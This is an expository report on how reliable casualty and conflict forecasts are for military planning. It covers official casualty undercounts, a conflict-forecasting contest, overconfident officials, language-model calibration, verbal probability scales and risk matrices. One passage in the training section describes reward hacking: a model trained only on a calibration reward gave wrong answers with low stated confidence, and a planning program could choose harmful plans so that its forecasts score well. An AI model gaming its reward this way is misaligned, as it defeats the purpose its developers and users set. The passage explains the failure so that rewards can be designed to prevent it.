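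Their method has limits too. Witnesses can be mistaken about whether a neighbour was a fighter. The investigation covered inhabited areas, but many of the coalition's 14,000 strikes hit elsewhere, so one in five may be too high for the whole campaign. Even so, the resulting errors would have to be very large to account for a 31-fold gap.

In 2021 the New York Times published the Civilian Casualty Files, more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian harm. Azmat Khan, who reported on them, found that military investigators had rarely visited strike sites or interviewed survivors. Official counts could therefore be low partly because investigators missed deaths.

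Whether an AI system looks well calibrated depends on which rate we compare it with. Suppose software assigns a 1% chance of civilian deaths to each of 1,000 strikes, which implies that about ten will kill civilians. At the official rate, about six would, so the software would slightly overestimate the risk. At Khan and Gopal's rate, 200 would, so it would underestimate the risk by a factor of 20. A developer who trained the system on official records would be calibrating it to the lower rate.

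Neither investigation can show how accurate the military's collateral damage estimates were. A strike that was expected to cause three casualties and killed two civilians counts as harmful in both records, even though the estimate was nearly right.

### A contest in forecasting conflict deaths

Researchers who forecast deaths in armed conflict have a much better public record. Hegre and colleagues organised a forecasting contest through VIEWS, a conflict early-warning project, and received 24 entries from 13 teams. The teams forecast monthly deaths in fighting that involves a state, either for every country or for small squares of land in Africa and the Middle East. Each entry could include up to 1,000 possible death counts for each place and month, so the organisers could score the whole range of outcomes instead of one guess.

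The teams made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data available by the previous October. They also forecast the period from July 2024 to June 2025 before it began. In an earlier VIEWS contest, most models did worse than a forecast that the number of deaths would stay the same, which showed why simple benchmarks are necessary.

Mittermaier and colleagues report scores for their entry. The table compares their main model with a forecast of no deaths anywhere and with each year's best simple benchmark. The scores are continuous ranked probability scores for the squares of land, so lower is better.

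| Year | No deaths anywhere | Best simple benchmark | Main model | Improvement on best benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1444 | 0.1443 | 0.1300 | 9.9% |
| 2019 | 0.1154 | 0.1068 | 0.1010 | 5.4% |
| 2020 | 0.1319 | 0.1230 | 0.1180 | 4.1% |
| 2021 | 0.9398 | 0.9279 | 0.9246 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.1375 | 1.1311 | 1.1274 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.2236 | 0.2234 | 0.2147 | 3.9% |

The model beat every simple benchmark in every year, but never by as much as 10%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model because nobody could have known in advance which benchmark would do best. The small margins also probably understate its gains, because almost every square is peaceful. Still, the model gained least in 2021 and 2022, when the scores were worst because a few places had extremely high death tolls, and a warning would be most valuable in such cases.

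The advantage mostly disappears when the model's forecast is reduced to a single number. Its most likely death count had a larger average error than a forecast of zero deaths in 2018, 2022 and 2023, and only a slightly smaller error in the other years. A planning program that reduces a full forecast to one casualty figure could likewise discard most of the information about risk.

Recent losses can be a poor guide too. One benchmark assumed that each square's latest death count would continue, with some random variation. Its forecast for 2023 used deaths from October 2022 and scored 9.75, more than 40 times worse than a forecast of no deaths. A staff that projects last month's losses forward just after a major battle could make the same mistake.

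Mittermaier and colleagues found that their model was better at predicting where people would die than when. For one square of Cameroon near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the model's simulated outcomes had no deaths, but a significant number of people actually died.

The teams could see the results for 2018 to 2023 while they designed their entries, so the forecasts for 2024 and 2025 are a stronger test. PRIO reported in February 2025 that a simple benchmark was in the lead. Mittermaier's team were among its closest challengers in the forecasts for squares of land. In the March 2026 version of their paper, the team report that they finished first among the contributions at that level. That ranking compares the contributions with each other, so it doesn't establish that the team beat the benchmark.

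*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes another model, HydraNet, which uses only the pattern of past violence. It beat an older VIEWS model on average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks violent places above peaceful ones. A no-change forecast did much worse than both models on most measures but remained competitive on the Brier score. HydraNet therefore seems more useful for choosing which places to watch than for estimating how likely violence is in each.

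The researchers in this contest had decades of data, a common scoring rule and thousands of places to test, and they still struggled to beat simple forecasts by much. Precise casualty predictions from an AI system, which has far fewer comparable cases to draw on, should therefore require strong evidence. Military forecasts could still be more accurate than the contest's, because a staff knows its own plan, forces and timing, while the contestants had to predict what governments and rebels would decide to do. The contest covered only deaths, so it can't be used to judge forecasts of wounded soldiers.

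### How well officials judge probabilities

A poor AI estimate might still be better than the human judgment it replaces. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, mostly while they were studying at military colleges. They made 63,130 judgments on questions such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

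The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Answering 50% to every question would have earned a better score of 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than 0.250. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Being less certain about every answer would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

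Friedman gave some participants a short text about the overconfidence of earlier groups. Those who read it scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't (lower is better). This is a large gain for about two minutes of reading, but they still did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question.

The wording of a question also affected the answers. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that one statement was true and others for the chance that its opposite was true. The two average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. An officer who asks "How likely are casualties?" may therefore get a more worrying answer than one who asks "How likely is it that everyone returns safely?" A staff could ask both questions and check whether the answers add up to 100%.

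The survey measured quick judgments, mostly about present facts, and did not test casualty estimates from a staff that had days to study a plan. The officials were even more overconfident about future events, though those questions may have been harder. Working analysts can do better. Friedman cites a study of a Canadian intelligence unit whose 1,514 forecasts were underconfident overall, and smaller American studies with mixed results.

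Human staff are therefore easy to outperform when they answer quickly, but may be much harder to outperform when they work carefully and get feedback. A vendor that claims its AI beats human forecasters should say which of these conditions it tested. The results also suggest that an officer's agreement with a casualty estimate is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

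## Are the probabilities that language models state calibrated?

The officials in Friedman's survey were badly overconfident, so a language model could be far from perfect and still estimate probabilities better than a hurried officer. The best AI systems now forecast public events about as well as very good human forecasters. Tests on armed conflict are less encouraging, though they mostly used older models. None of the tests below compares a model's casualty estimate for a real military plan with the actual losses.

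### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

Suppose a user asks a language model whether a plan will cause any casualties and tells it to answer with one word. The model assigns a probability, called a next-word probability, to every word it could write next, perhaps 30% to "yes" and 70% to "no". *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reading these probabilities requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies often don't give their customers.

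The user could instead ask the question 100 times and count the answers. If the software picks each word at random according to its probability, about 30 of the answers will be "yes". If it always picks the most likely word, all 100 will be "no".

The next-word probability and the frequency across runs can also differ when the model reasons before it answers. Suppose the reasoning mentions enemy artillery in 30 runs out of 100. When the model then answers, the next-word probability of "yes" may be close to 100% in those runs and close to zero in the other 70. The model would answer "yes" in about 30% of runs, but the next-word probability wouldn't be near 30% in any of them.

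A stated probability is the percentage a model writes when a user asks for one. For example, the model might have a 60% chance of writing "5%", a 30% chance of writing "10%" and a 10% chance of writing "20%". These chances describe which figure the model will write, not how likely casualties are. The average over many runs would be 8%, but a user who asks once sees only one of the three figures.

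A user could therefore get 30%, zero or 8% from the same model and the same plan, depending on the method. Each method needs its own calibration test. Agreement between repeated answers can't replace this test, because the model may make the same mistaken assumption every time.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a language model learns how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express it. This is a good reason not to assume that stated probabilities are calibrated, though they could still be.

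### Early findings

Early research focused on internal probabilities. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5 and other models of the time answered many questions correctly, but the probabilities they assigned to candidate answers often didn't match how often those answers were right.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) defined two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to one of its own answers being correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability it assigns to knowing the answer to a question. Researchers can compare P(IK) with the share of correct answers the model gives when asked the question repeatedly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count this research among the early evidence that models can express calibrated confidence with appropriate prompting.

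Developers also began training models on human feedback, which makes a model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that this training can distort a model's internal probabilities. This is plausible because people may prefer a confident answer to one that describes the uncertainty accurately. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also summarise a 2023 study by Xiong and colleagues, which found that the probabilities models stated were often overconfident, although more capable models tended to do better.

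### How well current models judge their own answers

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they kept private, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Some questions required spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. For each question, the model chose one of four answers and stated the probability that it was right.

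Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who guesses at random and always states 25% would score 0.1875 on such questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one volunteer can't represent people in general.

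A model can also improve its Brier score by answering more questions correctly, so the score doesn't measure calibration alone. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two best scores even though it was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models' average stated confidence with how often they were right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier version of the test and mildly overconfident in the version with buried evidence. A planning program's calibration could therefore change whenever its developer switches models.

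These tests ask about facts that are already settled. A casualty estimate concerns something that hasn't happened yet, so forecasting tests are more relevant.

### Forecasts of public events

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions that are unresolved when the forecasts arrive, so models can't have seen the answers. It compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *ForecastBench* (2024) reported that the best models did worse than the superforecasters in the first results. The superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 to GPT-4.5's 0.101 (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

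By July 2026 several systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with searches for recent information. The institute tested whether Cassi's system was less accurate than the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a result at least this unfavourable to Cassi 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. The tests found no clear difference, but this doesn't prove that none exists, and the institute describes parity only as likely.

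The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and compares them with current systems by statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the institute itself acknowledges that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time.

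A more serious problem for military use is that a model can copy its forecasts on some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome. Market prices are already good forecasts, but a secret plan has no market price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In a pseudonymous forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that clearly beat the market price after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

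Copying can't be the whole explanation, because 17 systems also ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking that uses no market questions. Its questions come from data series on subjects such as economics, share prices and armed conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks language models may have an advantage on these questions because answering them mostly involves looking up data and establishing base rates. This is encouraging for casualty estimates when good records exist.

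Prophet Arena is another forecasting test that compares models with market prices. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), five models had Brier scores between 0.18 and 0.22, similar to the market's. All five were better calibrated than the market, so the market probably had better resolution.

Metaculus's top human forecasters outscored teams of AI systems in all four of its quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the differences could have been due to chance. As of May 2026, the top humans were still ahead of individual AI systems. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

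The win shows that AI can compete with strong human forecasters, but luck plays a large part in a single tournament. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likens such results to exhibition matches rather than stringent head-to-head tests.

### Tests on armed conflict

Tests of war forecasting have used weaker models and produced much worse results. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 predicted monthly deaths in five countries between 2020 and 2024. Without any recent information, GPT-4's average error was 513 deaths a month in Sudan and 326 in Somalia. With news summaries and the previous 12 weeks' death counts, the errors rose to 518 and 363.

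The extra information appeared to help in Iran, where the error fell from 176 to 97, and in Israel, where it fell from 218 to 94. But GPT-4's published results for Israel with the extra information are all identical to LLaMA-2's results for Israel without it. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, so the improvement in Israel may not be real.

In other tests, models predict only whether violence will escalate. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes 660 such cases. When given no evidence, Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that the researchers classed as under-covered, but violence escalated in only 53. GPT-4o missed every escalation in eight other countries. A model that always gives the same answer for a country can't be used to detect changes in the danger there.

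*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) gave Llama 3.3 much better evidence, including conflict statistics and forecasts from conventional statistical models. In 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, the model had to predict whether deaths over the next two weeks would exceed 130% of the recent level. Deaths exceeded that threshold in 65 cases (21%).

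The researchers tested six versions. One asked the model for a single answer. The most successful version had the model identify why it was uncertain and then take a step that addressed that reason, such as comparing conflicting sources. The researchers scored the yes-or-no predictions with F1, a measure that combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of escalations that were predicted, with higher scores being better. The table adds two simple forecasters for comparison, and its numbers of warnings are calculated from the published scores.

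| Forecaster | Warnings | Warnings that were right | Escalations caught | F1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, single answer | about 115 | 22% | 38% | 0.278 | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.3, best version | about 167 | 26% | 68% | 0.379 | 0.166 |
| Always predict escalation | 310 | 21% | 100% | 0.347 | 0.790 |
| Always state 21% | – | – | – | – | 0.166 |

Always predicting escalation would have given a higher F1 than five of the six versions achieved. The best version scored only slightly higher than that, and its advantage over most of the others was too small to rule out chance.

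The Brier scores are more relevant to a casualty estimate because they use the model's confidence. Nemkova and Indukuri recalibrated that confidence against known outcomes before scoring it, but it still did no better than stating 21% every time. The confidence had almost no resolution, meaning that it barely separated likely events from unlikely ones, and recalibration can't correct that.

Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o are far behind the systems that now rival superforecasters, so newer models might forecast conflict much better than these results suggest. The results still show that a vendor needs to compare a model with the base rate before claiming that it can forecast conflict.

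### How the question changes the number

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested newer models on the 2026 war in the Middle East, which began after the models' training ended. They gave each model only news published before a given moment, then asked it about events such as retaliation, airspace closures and ground operations. Two researchers had to extract the probabilities by hand because the models didn't always state them in a standard form.

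When the researchers asked just before the war how likely American strikes on Iran were, all the models treated them as imminent. But when asked separately whether the United States might prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model gave much more weight to reports of progress in negotiations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent across the two questions. The wording of a question had a similar effect on the officials in Friedman's survey.

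Telling a model how to reason can also change the accuracy of its forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many such instructions on models with Brier scores of about 0.22. A superforecaster's instruction on combining conditional odds worsened the score by 0.023. Several others seemed to help, but when many instructions are tested, some will look good by luck.

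A prompt that helps in testing may not help later. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a prompt for GPT-4.1 that developers had revised by comparing its forecasts with those of the Metaculus community. The revised prompt beat the original in that comparison, but in a live tournament it scored 2.76 points per question, while the original scored 4.71.

Asking the model repeatedly and averaging its answers removes some of the randomness. In the earlier example, where the model writes 5%, 10% or 20%, the standard deviation is about 4.6 percentage points for a single answer and about 0.9 for the average of 25 answers. In a survey of people who built forecasting systems for an autumn 2025 tournament, 86% of the winners combined several forecasts. But averaging can't remove an error that the model makes in every run.

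### Training models to give calibrated forecasts

Developers can train a model on questions with known outcomes and reward it for accurate probabilities. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose reward was the negative of the Brier score. Because that score is strictly proper, the model's expected reward is highest when it states its best estimate.

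This kind of training seems to work. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of a model with several scoring rules, and every version had a better Brier score and smaller calibration errors than the original. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that one 14-billion-parameter model matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. The survey treats this as tentative evidence that the right reward can partly make up for a model's smaller size.

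Training can also lower the confidence a model states when it is wrong. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that after calibration training, the model stated low confidence in most of its wrong answers. That would be useful in planning, because a commander could ask the staff to check the low-confidence estimates first.

Rewarding a model for accurate confidence can encourage wrong answers if the model also chooses the answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained with the Brier score as its only reward. The model became almost perfectly calibrated but got practically every answer wrong. It could earn nearly the maximum reward by giving a wrong answer and stating that the answer was almost certainly wrong.

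*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) avoids this by also rewarding correct answers. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is:

R = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model's expected reward is highest when it states q = p, and that reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² increases with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability.

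A program that writes both a plan and its casualty forecast could exploit a badly chosen reward in the same way. If developers rewarded only forecast accuracy, the program could earn a perfect score by proposing a plan certain to cause casualties and giving casualties a probability of 100%. Developers would have to reward good plans as well as accurate forecasts.

Another approach, which takes less computing power than training, is to adjust the model's forecasts afterwards. When Metaculus did this with a curve fitted to past results, the Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. It isn't clear whether training does better, and the survey recommends comparing the two using the same data, model and computing power.

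Both methods need many known outcomes, and armed forces have few comparable operations to draw them from. Developers could train on public questions instead and hope that the calibration carries over to military ones. But *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* notes that even a model that accurately estimates how likely its answers are to be correct on familiar questions does so less reliably when the questions change.

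### From public questions to military plans

Good tournament scores are evidence of good casualty estimates only if the two tasks are similar enough. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that forecasting tests include questions on chess ratings and podcast rankings, which may have little to do with a user's field. Tournament questions also usually resolve publicly within weeks or months, and forecasters can search the news for evidence. In one live test described in *AI forecasting in 2026*, removing an AI system's search tool made its Brier score 3.6 times worse.

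A planning program might have classified intelligence instead of news. That intelligence could be far better, but it could also contain deliberate deception, since the enemy has good reason to hide its forces. Only a test with such material could show how well a model forecasts from it.

The largest difference is that a casualty estimate is a conditional forecast. A tournament question might ask whether fighting will spread by December, while a commander wants to know how many casualties to expect if troops land by helicopter and how many if they go by road. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests about a year earlier by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement but still rated the systems below top superforecasters on conditional questions.

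The selective record of past missions can also mislead a model about the effect of a choice. If commanders use helicopters only where the enemy has no air defences, a model that relies on the helicopters' safety record might recommend a helicopter landing where air defences are strong. To estimate the effect of choosing helicopters, the model has to compare them with the alternative against the same enemy.

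Researchers can test this in simulated worlds, where they can change one decision and replay the future. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. Claude Opus 4.5 made forecasts first with no change to the game, then with one civilisation switching its government to a republic. The model's Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360. The difficulty of the second task can't fully explain this, because answering 50% every time would score 0.250. The conditional wording wasn't the cause, because the score was 0.165 when the researchers used that wording but changed nothing in the game.

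This was a small demonstration with one model and one kind of change. In a separate trial, nine other models forecast the altered game somewhat better when given information about the change. *CivWorldBench* (2026) also tested models on changes to simulated worlds. In one part of the test, six of 11 models scored below zero on the size of a change's effect, even when the score counted only predictions in the right direction. Similarly, a model used in military planning could correctly predict that air cover would reduce losses but greatly overestimate the reduction.

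In the game, models also underestimated the risk of bad outcomes. They had to state a level that a civilisation's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. For forecasts 180 to 210 turns ahead, the treasury fell below that level about half the time. These forecasts were about money in a game, not casualties in a war, but if a model made the same mistake with losses, a disaster it gave a 10% chance would happen about half the time. The game's computer opponents also follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill against them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do.

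A good record in forecasting tournaments supports using a model for public questions that a plan depends on, such as whether a neighbouring country will close its airspace or whether a ceasefire will last until the landing. The staff could compare the model's forecasts with their own and investigate any large disagreement.

Tournament results can also help an armed force choose which models to test. Across 30 models, those that did well on ForecastBench's data questions also tended to do well in the Freeciv game, so forecasting skill partly carries over. The rank correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and 0.43 over all periods. But a correlation between rankings can't show that a model's probabilities are calibrated in the new setting, and even the best model could assign a 5% chance of casualties to plans that cause them 20% of the time.

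## What do commanders understand by a "low chance of casualties"?

A well-calibrated forecast can still mislead its reader. A planner may write "low" to mean 30%, and a commander may read it as 2%. American officials had this problem in two famous decisions, once with words and once with percentages.

### The Bay of Pigs and the search for bin Laden

In early 1961 the CIA was planning to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles near the town of Trinidad, Cuba, to overthrow Fidel Castro. President Kennedy asked for a military review, and in February the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". General David Gray, who led the committee behind the review, later said his group had expected readers to take this as "not too good". *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Harvard teaching case (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), reports that the new administration took the phrase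 as close to an endorsement.

The Chiefs' memorandum gives no percentage for "fair", although later accounts often claim that it stood for 30%. The Chiefs wrote that ultimate success depended on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces, and they listed the degree of popular support among the unknowns. They therefore had little basis for judging the chance they called "fair".

The phrase also described an earlier plan, to land at Trinidad. Kennedy thought that plan too conspicuous, so the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs. The exiles were supposed to escape to the mountains if the landing failed, but the new site was surrounded by swamps and the mountains were 80 miles away. The Chiefs still preferred Trinidad, but senior civilians seem to have overlooked this. The invasion failed within three days.

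Numbers alone would not have prevented this misunderstanding. Officers who inspected the exiles' training camp put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15, and reported that the attack would fail without surprise. Together, these judgments allow at most about a 15% chance of success. In their next report, the Chiefs still said the plan could be expected to achieve initial success. The misunderstanding also went well beyond one phrase. The historian Gleijeses (1995), who interviewed many of those involved, concluded that the CIA and the White House wrongly assumed they were speaking the same language.

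Fifty years later, in spring 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him percentages when they disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) collects the figures from journalists' books, so they are second-hand. The leader of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95%, most people said about 80%, the senior CIA official Michael Morell said 60%, and some went as low as 30% or 40%. Obama reportedly complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on fifty-fifty.

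Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the confusion was avoidable. If the president finds estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% equally credible, he should average them to get 69%. He should give less weight to a less credible estimate, such as the 40%, which came from a team instructed to argue against the evidence.

Averaging works only when everyone has seen the same evidence. In another of their examples, two analysts start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air exercises and moves to 40%. An analyst who knew both facts should be above 40%. If the two clues are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule gives about 84%.

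Obama's fifty-fifty estimate may also have been more reasonable than Friedman and Zeckhauser allow. If he suspected his advisers of the overconfidence that Friedman later found in his survey, he would have been right to discount their figures. Bin Laden was in the compound, but one outcome can't show whether 50% or 69% was the better estimate. The percentages did at least show Obama that his advisers disagreed, which he might not have known if they had all said "probably".

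### Fixed meanings for words

American intelligence agencies discovered in 1951 that people could understand the same phrase to mean very different odds. An official estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a reader at the State Department had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

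Kent and a colleague drew up a scale of five phrases, each with a number and a margin. "Probably not", for example, meant 30%, give or take ten points. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that the scale gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning no matter how carefully an analyst chose the words. Kent gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt the scale.

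ODNI's *ICD 203*, a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, now requires analysts to use one of two sets of seven terms to express likelihood. The British government has a similar scale, the probability yardstick.

| ICD 203 | UK yardstick | Kent's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Almost certainly not: 2–12% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | – |
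| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Probably not: 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% | Chances about even: 40–60% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Probable: 63–87% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | – |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more | Almost certain: 87–99% |

A 42% chance of casualties is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about even" on Kent's scale. A coalition headquarters could receive both the American and British descriptions of the same plan.

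None of these scales defines "low", but risk managers use the word with their own probability ranges. In the *Risk Likelihood Descriptor* (2018), a chart from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, "low" means 21% to 40%. "Very low" means 1% to 20%, with the explanation that the event "could happen, but probably never will". That explanation is wrong for anything a force does repeatedly. At 20% per mission, the chance of casualties in at least one of five independent missions is 67%. The *Risk Management Toolkit* from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, uses "unlikely" for 11% to 40%. A scale for military accidents uses the same word only for a chance of less than one in a million over the life of a piece of equipment.

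Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. Suppose a commander's staff describe a mine on the road and an ambush as each "unlikely", and the two dangers are independent. Under the American directive, each has a probability between 20% and 45%. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore between 1 − 0.8² = 36% and 1 − 0.55² = 70%, so two "unlikely" dangers can add up to a "likely" one. The commander can calculate the combined risk if the staff give percentages, but can't detect it from the words alone.

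### What readers make of the words

Military readers disagree about these phrases as much as Kent's colleagues did. In a 1970s experiment, 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports saw sentences that were identical except for the probability phrase, and wrote down the percentage each one suggested. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but disagreed widely on most of the others. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other phrases. "Low chance" is the sort of phrase that readers interpret differently.

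Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people tend to assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a more severe outcome. Commanders might therefore take "a low chance of casualties" to mean a higher probability than "a low chance of delay", even if the program used the same cut-off for both.

Phrases that express the same probability can also lead to different decisions. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed in 1999 that people would recommend a medical treatment with "some possibility" of success but not one whose success was "quite uncertain", although they judged the two phrases to mean about the same probability. The first phrase draws attention to success and the second to failure. In the same way, "some chance of casualties" and "casualties are unlikely" could describe the same plan but lead commanders to different choices.

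A glossary does little to fix this. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements that used the American directive's terms. One group had no definitions, a second could click to open the table of probability bands, a third could see a term's band by moving the mouse over it, and a fourth saw the band in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". People's interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time without definitions and 66% of the time with the numbers in brackets. The other two methods didn't help much.

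A verbal label may be unnecessary when the reader has the number. David Mandel and Daniel Irwin (2021) tested this with 1,202 people who received probabilities as words, as numbers or as both. Numbers, with or without words, produced better agreement with the official scale than words alone on all three of the researchers' measures, and also helped people distinguish high probabilities from low ones. Adding words to numbers brought no further benefit. This is a good reason to show the percentage first in a casualty estimate and treat the label as optional.

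In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that national security professionals were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information first, when descriptions of those actions gave the chances in numbers rather than words. This is direct evidence against the common objection that a number makes a shaky estimate look scientific and encourages leaders to gamble on it, and the participants were similar to the people who would use a planning system. However, the decisions were hypothetical, and greater caution is an improvement only if the action was a bad one.

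The same researchers found that giving numerical probabilities made the professionals' overconfidence worse, especially among those who were worst at estimating. A staff officer who has to turn a vague feeling into a percentage may choose one that is too extreme, so numbers help the people reading an estimate more reliably than the person making it.

### Risk matrices

Many military labels combine two judgments. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Risk Analysis* (2016) set out a common vocabulary for risk across the US armed forces, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 3105.01B* (2023), a later edition, grades the probability of an event and its consequences on separate levels. A risk matrix turns two such grades into one rating. *Risk Assessment Matrix* reproduces an older version from the US Army:

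| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Moderate |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Moderate | Low |
| Marginal | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Moderate | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A commander who sees only the final rating can't tell whether "low" refers to a small chance of serious harm or a large chance of trivial harm. The software used in Gaza reportedly showed a colour instead of a word.

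The rating can also put plans in the wrong order. Suppose a headquarters calls one to four casualties "marginal", five to 19 "critical" and 20 or more "catastrophic". It calls a probability below 5% "unlikely" and one from 20% to 50% "occasional", and it shows a "low" rating in green and a "moderate" one in yellow.

| Plan | Forecast | Cell in the matrix | Colour | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
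| Road | 25% chance of one casualty | Marginal, occasional | Yellow | 0.25 |
| Helicopter | 4% chance of 15 casualties | Critical, unlikely | Green | 0.60 |

The helicopter plan gets the better colour even though its expected casualties are more than twice as high. A commander who especially dreads a large loss would have even more reason to prefer the road.

Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that risk matrices in general are prone to such reversals. Plans with equal expected casualties lie along a curve, because a higher probability offsets a lower severity, but the matrix's cells have straight edges. Wherever the curve crosses a cell, plans with more and fewer expected casualties get the same rating. Under the definitions above, a 4% chance of 20 casualties and a 4% chance of 400 are both "moderate". Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than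 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

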